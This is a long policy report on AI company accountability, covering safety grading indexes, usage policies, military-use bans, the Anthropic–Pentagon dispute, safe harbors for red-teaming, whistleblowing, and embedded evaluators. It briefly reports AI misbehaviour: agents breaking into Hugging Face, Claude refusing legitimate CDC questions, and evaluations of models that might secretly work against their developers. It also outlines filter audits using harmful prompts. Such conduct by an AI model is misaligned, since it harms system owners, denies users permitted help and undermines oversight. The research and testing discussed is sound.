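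Wan and colleagues note that five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. If Wan and colleagues are right about the big developers, a ranking gives companies a reason to get off the bottom but little reason to rise past the middle. It evidently didn't have even that effect on xAI or Mistral, which finished near the bottom of both this index and the Future of Life Institute's.

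### What companies did after being graded

The best evidence that a scorecard changed anything comes from the 2024 edition of the transparency index. The researchers relied on what companies had already published for the first edition, but for the second they asked each company to submit a report, and 14 did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. All eight companies in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one.

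The index is the obvious cause, because the new information appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. Some of these gains took little effort, however, as several companies earned points by clarifying that they did not use human workers to create training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports, so the researchers had to compile the information themselves.

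Five of the eight companies in the Winter 2025 index also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, a first according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). No law requires companies to answer, so the index almost certainly explains why they did. The answers had some value beyond the grades because they included details of internal policies that companies had not published. But participation didn't grow in 2026, when the number of companies answering was again five, this time out of nine, and xAI dropped out.

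The index's effect on whistleblowing policies is less clear. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The institute's survey included 16 questions on the subject, which a company seeking a better grade could have used as a checklist. But California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also protects employees who report serious risks. A company that had to set up a reporting channel anyway would have found it easy to publish the policy, so the index may have influenced what companies made public more than whether they had a policy.

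Legal deadlines explain the fuller safety frameworks better than the grades do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated frameworks, and the institute links this to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. The four companies that had no framework in June 2026 got the four lowest grades in that domain. Three of them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had already been graded in at least one earlier edition, so a bad grade alone had not been enough to make them publish one.

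A deadline isn't always enough either, since Mistral is based in the European Union and still had no framework. The four biggest developers had frameworks, but they weakened the pause pledges in them while being graded by the institute.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, but it is hard to tell how much the index contributed. The reviewers praised its framework for describing risks in more detail and noted that it had done more internal and external testing. Meta had a poor grade to improve, but it was also preparing for new laws and building more capable models that needed more testing, so it might have done the same work without the index.

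### The campaigner as examiner

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. Cumming reports that when the institute released the Winter 2025 index, its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, complained that US AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Two months later, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Some of the index's reviewers are also campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI rules.

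The institute responds that the reviewers set the grades, not the institute itself. It excluded reviewers with conflicts of interest and published the evidence it gave the rest, so anyone who thinks a grade is unfair can check the same material. This partly answers the objection, but the institute still chose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence.

One of those choices is hard to defend. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute lists that statement as one of its own projects. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, full marks instead of zero on one of them would add only about 0.07 to a company's overall score, but that is more than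 three times the increase OpenAI needed for a C+.

Other evidence suggests that the institute's politics didn't determine the ranking. Among the eight companies that appear in both its index and Stanford's, Anthropic ranks first in both, and xAI and Mistral are in the bottom three in both. Both indexes have the weakness of rewarding disclosure, but the Stanford researchers use different indicators and aren't running the same campaign. They have had to manage a conflict of interest too, because Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 edition, took a job at Google that October. The team had already settled the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his work.

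### Who decides what counts most

The institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give the indicators in a domain. For example, a company might have a generous reward scheme for people who find flaws and good internal tests, but no human uplift trials. A reviewer who cares most about biological weapons might give it a D for risk assessment, while another might give it a B. The published grade would be a C, which neither reviewer gave. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed.

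Fixed weights would be more transparent but not necessarily fairer, as the equal weighting in the White House study showed. A reviewer with discretion can also recognise when a company has a policy but mostly doesn't follow it. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, and a checklist would probably have given Meta the points for it, but the panel marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that bars someone from criticising the company).

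The institute could continue to let reviewers use their discretion and publish the range of grades in each domain without saying who gave each grade. Readers could then tell whether a change between editions is larger than the usual disagreement among reviewers.

### Grades for documents

A more basic objection is that a company can improve its grade by writing things down. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in production. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't judge practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

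The grades rest partly on evidence other than documents. Four of the nine indicators for current harms come from benchmarks that test the models, and reviewers also considered lawsuits and reported incidents. xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children. But if all indicators within a domain counted equally, the four benchmarks would make up only about 7% of the overall score.

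None of the institute's 37 indicators covers which content filters an API provider leaves on by default. The Stanford index has indicators on protections for outside developers and business customers, but companies earn those points by disclosing the protections. A provider could therefore earn the point by fully describing an optional filter that stays off unless someone asks for it.

An audit modelled on Gender Shades could fill this gap. Researchers would open an ordinary customer account with each provider, leave the settings unchanged, and send every API the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them. They would count the harmful answers each API gave and the harmless requests it blocked. If they counted only harmful answers, a provider could get a perfect score by blocking nearly everything. The researchers would then give the companies a few weeks' notice, publish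 the results by name, and repeat the test with new prompts after the next model release. To avoid the weakness of the 2018 comparison, they should test every provider at the start, including those they don't plan to name until later.

### Mistral and the open-model complaint

Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 index, told AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit the way it develops models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, as do the three Chinese companies in the index, which also ranked in the bottom half. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and never got an answer.

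Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent this. It also can't monitor how customers use the model on someone else's computer, as it could if it hosted the model itself.

But most of Mistral's low grade has little to do with openness. It got an F in five of the six domains, including governance and safety frameworks, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy. Openness also helps a company's score on the Stanford index. Stanford CRFM reports that developers of open-weight models outscored the others in every domain, yet Mistral still finished in the bottom three.

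Mistral published the parameters of its Mistral 3 models in December 2025 but kept the training data secret. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called this "open-washing" and argued that outsiders can't properly evaluate a model without documentation of its data. This secrecy weakens Mistral's case that outside scrutiny can replace some of the practices the institute grades.

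About a month after the index came out, Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images for safety problems. It is useful to deployers, who can run it themselves with any model. Mistral's last-place ranking probably didn't prompt the release, since a company would normally need more than a month to train and test a classifier. Shieldstral is a default safeguard only if Mistral turns it on for customers automatically.

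## Usage policies: what they forbid, who enforces them and how they change

The Stanford index gives developers points for disclosing how they enforce their usage policies. These policies cover far more than content filters do, and each developer writes its own. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Deployers can run into trouble because an app that one developer allows may break another's rules. Klyman also found that developers used their policies to keep out competitors or particular industries, and rarely explained how they enforced them.

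### From a rule to a closed account

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends a request to its models, including deployers, firms that reach Claude through a cloud company, and people who use a deployer's product and have probably never heard of the policy. In practice, the deployer has to make sure its users follow the rules, because Anthropic can close the deployer's account.

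A team at Anthropic monitors use of the models. If it suspects a breach, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. A blocked request doesn't count as a breach by itself, which is sensible because filters often stop harmless requests. A customer who loses an account may not open another. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers who break the rules can also lose access, but they can appeal.

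OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022, developers had to get the company's approval before an application went live, and until November 2022 they had to register it. OpenAI then switched to automated and manual monitoring. The earlier checks went further than the list of developers of children's products that RJ Cross of PIRG now wants providers to keep. Reviewing every application would be expensive now that OpenAI has far more customers, but asking on a sign-up form whether a product is for children would cost little.

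### Where the policies agree and differ

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of the worst uses. Both ban help with weapons, the sexual exploitation of children, malicious hacking and the promotion of suicide. Both also restrict the use of their models' output to train other models, a rule that protects their business as well as the public. They differ more on ordinary uses:

| Subject | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
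|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans all sexually explicit content |
| Politics | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception, such as fake messages from a candidate |
| Policing | Allows uses that OpenAI has reviewed and approved | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or arrest |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, who can change the decision, and notice to the person affected |
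| Chatbots for the public | Bans impersonation and claims that the AI holds professional credentials | Requires the deployer to say that the user is talking to an AI |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for specific partners | Tailored contracts for some government customers |

Google's December 2024 policy banned many of the same uses but allowed exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic purposes. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models banned using them for violence, fraud and, unusually, any military purpose.

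Usage policies could hinder people checking the safeguards. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids customers from bypassing its guardrails without permission. Researchers who ran the Gender Shades-style test of default filters described earlier could therefore lose their OpenAI accounts. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement could keep researchers out. Campaigners could ask for a written exemption for good-faith testing, which would require very little of a provider.

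### Rules that a provider can't see a customer break

Some breaches are visible in the request, such as asking for instructions for making a nerve agent, a subject a classifier can recognise. Others depend on what happens after the model has answered.

Under Anthropic's policy, an insurer that uses Claude to assess claims may pay a claim automatically where the law allows, because that decision wholly favours the customer. If Claude recommends refusing the claim or paying only part of it, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer must tell the customer that it used AI. Anthropic's systems might capture the claim and the recommendation, but they wouldn't show whether an employee read the recommendation carefully, approved it as a matter of routine or never looked at it.

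The same problem affects rules about consent and disclosure. Anthropic would usually learn of a breach only from a complaint, a journalist or a lawsuit. These rules still have some use, since a careful insurer will follow them.

### What the enforcement reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including covert propaganda campaigns and scams. Anthropic's reports tend to describe individual cases in more detail. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, that had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the attackers had done some damage.

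Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it enforced its policy by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That rule is easier to enforce than most because Anthropic can check who owns a customer without judging what the customer is doing.

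These reports are good evidence that the companies sometimes enforce their rules, but poor evidence of how much misuse gets through. Forty networks could be most of those using OpenAI's models or a small fraction of them. A rising count is also ambiguous. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. More users, better detection and more abuse could each explain part of that increase.

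A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by searching in two independent ways. Suppose its automated monitoring finds 40 abusive networks, and a separate team following up outside tips finds 30, of which monitoring had already caught 10. Monitoring caught a third of the team's networks. If it also caught a third of all networks, there are about 120 in total. The two searches together found 60, so about 60 remain unseen. The true number would be higher if both methods tend to catch the same clumsy users and miss the same skilled ones, which seems likely. But the public would still learn more from a rough estimate than from a list of successes, especially if the provider also published how long each network had operated and how many accounts it had closed by mistake.

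### Terms for a model that anyone can download

The licence for an open-weight model often includes a usage policy too. But once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't see their requests and has no account to close. It could sue, but it would have to find the user, persuade a court in the right country to hear the case and prove what the user did.

Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models shows how little such a clause can prevent. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off. Within days, Meta waived the ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

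Licence terms can still restrain large companies, which have lawyers and can expect to be sued if they break the terms. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can also enforce rules on its own customers. Some developers don't try to restrict use. Mistral, for example, released its Mistral 3 models under a standard open-source licence that lets people use them for any purpose.

### How Google and OpenAI dropped their military bans

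Military use is the best test of how long a ban lasts, because several companies have adopted one and then had a strong reason to abandon it. Google adopted its ban after staff protests. In 2018, employees learned that it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to stay out of warfare, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

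The staff almost certainly caused the change. Google was already doing the work and had no obvious commercial reason to stop. But similar protests failed elsewhere. In 2019, Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, and the company kept it. Google's employees may have had more influence because so many of them signed, or because the contract was worth less to Google than the scarce AI researchers it could lose.

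Google deleted the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect national security. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its red lines and said the deletion showed why voluntary principles can't replace regulation. The promise had lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside Google had the power to stop its removal.

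OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses more quietly, in January 2024. In the changelog entry for 10 January, it wrote only that it had updated its policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Journalists compared the two versions and reported the removal within days. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to protect critical networks from hackers. Critics replied that the new wording gave OpenAI too much discretion. An army can use a chatbot to write orders, analyse intelligence or plan supplies without asking it to design a weapon.

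OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban developing or using weapons, and the 2026 version keeps the ban in the same words. But the current policy lets OpenAI grant exceptions. The principles OpenAI published in July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They don't rule out offensive operations or targeting. OpenAI says targeting systems need closer review, and that a human need not approve each action if people have set limits on the type of target, the area and the duration.

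A company that reviews each military project can demand monitoring and refuse the worst ones, whereas a total ban may send the customer to a less careful supplier. But the new rule is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know which projects OpenAI had approved and why, rather than just whether the military was using its models at all. OpenAI says it will share what it learns from these decisions within the company. It promises to publish only the resulting changes to its principles, assuming that is what it means by communicating them "directly".

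### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had sold its models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under a special policy with fewer restrictions than its public one. By January 2026, the special policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive hacking, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

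In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei gave a different reason for each:

- **Surveillance.** The law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
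- **Autonomous weapons.** Current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, and offered to help make them more reliable.

The Pentagon objected mainly to a company having a say in the matter. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in the middle of an operation. This is a reasonable concern, since elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters. It applies less well to a limit that both sides agreed to in advance, because commanders would know about it when planning.

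On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that could bar it from military supply chains, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the limits. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that its models were essential to it. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

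The disputed limits were weak in practice. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its models, so its position was close to that of an open-weight developer. If the Pentagon had signed the contract and ignored the limits, Anthropic might never have known. The Pentagon may have taken the limits seriously because its lawyers would have, or because it disliked them in principle.

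### The deal that OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. The company claims to protect them better because it doesn't depend on contract terms alone. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls and classifiers it can update, and some of its staff have security clearance to work alongside the government.

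OpenAI is right that a safeguard it operates is worth more than a promise it can't check, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the published terms mostly repeat existing law. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", so this term has no effect where none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes can't loosen it. The published excerpt gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but doesn't specify which version of the surveillance laws applies.

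The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so the public had to trust its account of the rest. After widespread criticism, OpenAI added terms on 2 March that ban the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was one of Amodei's main worries. The new terms took three days, which suggests that public pressure can improve a contract quickly when the company wants to defend its reputation and the customer doesn't mind much. OpenAI said the change clarified principles that both sides already shared.

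Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike the Google employees of 2018, they were defending a competitor's limits, and their employers could keep selling to the Pentagon.

### When a safeguard counts as a security risk

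Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. It won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own models. She noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

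Anthropic lost the second case in September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws differ on motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant no harm, but held that the second law doesn't require bad intent. The Pentagon's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

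The court relied partly on Anthropic's safeguards. It cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. According to Judge Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The court also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations, so the two sides' accounts conflict.

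MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get the company designated a supply chain risk. The designation's effects extend beyond the Pentagon's own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors and subcontractors who rely on Claude now face legal risk and disruption. A supplier of aircraft parts, for example, might drop Claude from its office software to avoid that risk.

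The Pentagon still held its view in November, when Under Secretary Emil Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's public policy does ban both, but according to the court, the company had agreed to drop all but two restrictions for the Pentagon. The government has asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

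### Who can hold a company to its own ban?

The people a usage policy protects are usually not parties to it. An American whose movements the government tracks has no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI, and a child with a talking bear has none with the company whose model runs the toy. If the company and its customer agree to drop a limit, the person it protected can't object and may never find out. Google and OpenAI could therefore remove their bans without asking anyone.

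A company that refuses to drop a limit can delay a determined customer and draw public attention, but it can't stop a use that its competitors allow. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the customer, but Americans gained little protection from mass surveillance unless those eight suppliers had similar terms. Pause pledges have the same weakness.

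The Pentagon was also an unusual customer. A toymaker that dislikes a provider's rules can complain or leave, but the US government could threaten to seize control of the product, tell other firms to stop buying it and argue in court that the rules were dangerous. Harris and Cho also note that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, so refusing may have won Anthropic some customers. A smaller company with one large government contract might not be able to wait for new customers.

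Campaigners can make it harder for a company to change its policy unnoticed, though they can't stop the change. OpenAI announced its latest changes a month before they took effect, which gave people time to object. It could also publish the old and new wording side by side, and list the exceptions it has granted by type of customer and use. If OpenAI had done that in January 2024, the public would have learned from the company itself that it was ending its military ban.

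## Open letters and pressure from staff, researchers and users

In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter, organised by Shayne Longpre of MIT and others, asking AI companies to protect people who test models in good faith. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the kind of rule they wanted softened. Staff and users have since run their own campaigns. A few of these campaigns got what they wanted within days, but most have got only part of it.

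### Protection for outside testers

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will urge a child to kill herself has to send it the kind of request a bully would send. That request may break the usage policy, and automated monitoring can't detect the tester's motive. If the provider closes the account, the study ends, and the tester can't check later whether the provider fixed the problem. The tester could also face a lawsuit, since deliberately getting past a safeguard may breach the contract and could, on a broad reading, violate US anti-hacking law. This risk can stop a study even if no provider sues, because a university's lawyers may advise against doing the study.

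The research paper behind the letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposes two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbor would commit it not to close those researchers' accounts. The most important condition is that the company shouldn't have "sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time, because it would be judging the motives of researchers whose findings may make its product look bad.

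A safe harbor wouldn't stop a provider's filters from blocking harmful requests, and it wouldn't protect anyone who used an answer to hurt people. These limits address the objection that criminals could claim to be researchers.

Staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft spoke at an October 2024 workshop on outside testing, where many speakers repeated the call for safe harbors, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

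Two years later, in November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies still restricted such testing. Other developers may have done more to allow it, but anyone comparing the defaults that deployers get has to test these two.

### The right to warn

Employees know things that outside testers can't discover, but their contracts may stop them from speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was making departing staff give up either their freedom to criticise the company or shares they had already earned. Some stood to lose millions of dollars. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause.

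OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, according to الوفد's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, an Egyptian newspaper report that cites Bloomberg. That August, Altman repeated that the company had removed the clauses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The cause is unusually clear because OpenAI acted within about a week of the Vox report.

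In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked for more. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
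- not punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important. The company had met most of the first demand before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused it to do so.

In 2025, a coalition led by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, made a narrower request, asking developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Employees could then see whom they may report to and what protection the company promises, and outsiders could compare the policies. OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs by June 2026. The campaign deserves some credit for this, as do California's law and the Future of Life Institute's grading.

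A published policy doesn't guarantee that people will feel safe using it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what the researchers shared.

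Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators may never hear about some problems if that fear is widespread. The dispute is closely related to the last demand in the 2024 letter, which companies have the most reason to resist because it covers their secrets.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

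In July 2026, staff warned in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the most advanced work.

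More than 1,200 employees had signed the letter by the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the AI blogger thezvi, cites a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was absent from the signatories.

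Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but this required little of them because the signatories addressed the government and didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement's wording was too soft. For example, "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's break-ins to the end of humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views sign. The ambiguity is probably why so many senior people signed, but it also makes it hard to say what would meet the demand. No international system for slowing AI development was operating by December 2026.

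On 12 September, six weeks after the statement, Amodei pledged to give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic could carry out this promise by itself. Altman called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

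The statement may have shown both men how worried their staff were, but its signatories hadn't asked for evaluators. Two other events are at least as likely to have prompted the pledges. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned days before Amodei's essay, saying that the top AI companies were not behaving responsibly.

### Who got in, and on what terms

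A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic and helps promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that the two companies' press releases didn't address this conflict.

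On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also admitted six people from METR, the non-profit that tracks safety frameworks. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

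These terms are better than those METR had a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible during them.

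According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic chose METR and made the promise voluntarily, while a bank can't choose its examiners or remove them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

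| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Accenture (Faculty) | Model abilities, resistance to attack, and whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays, and the two are business partners |
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
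| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
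| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman has therefore only partly kept his promise. OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

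Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which may partly explain the sharp headline, but the article draws the limits it describes largely from the companies' and evaluators' own announcements.

Under their agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim without independent proof. It can still tell readers that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions.

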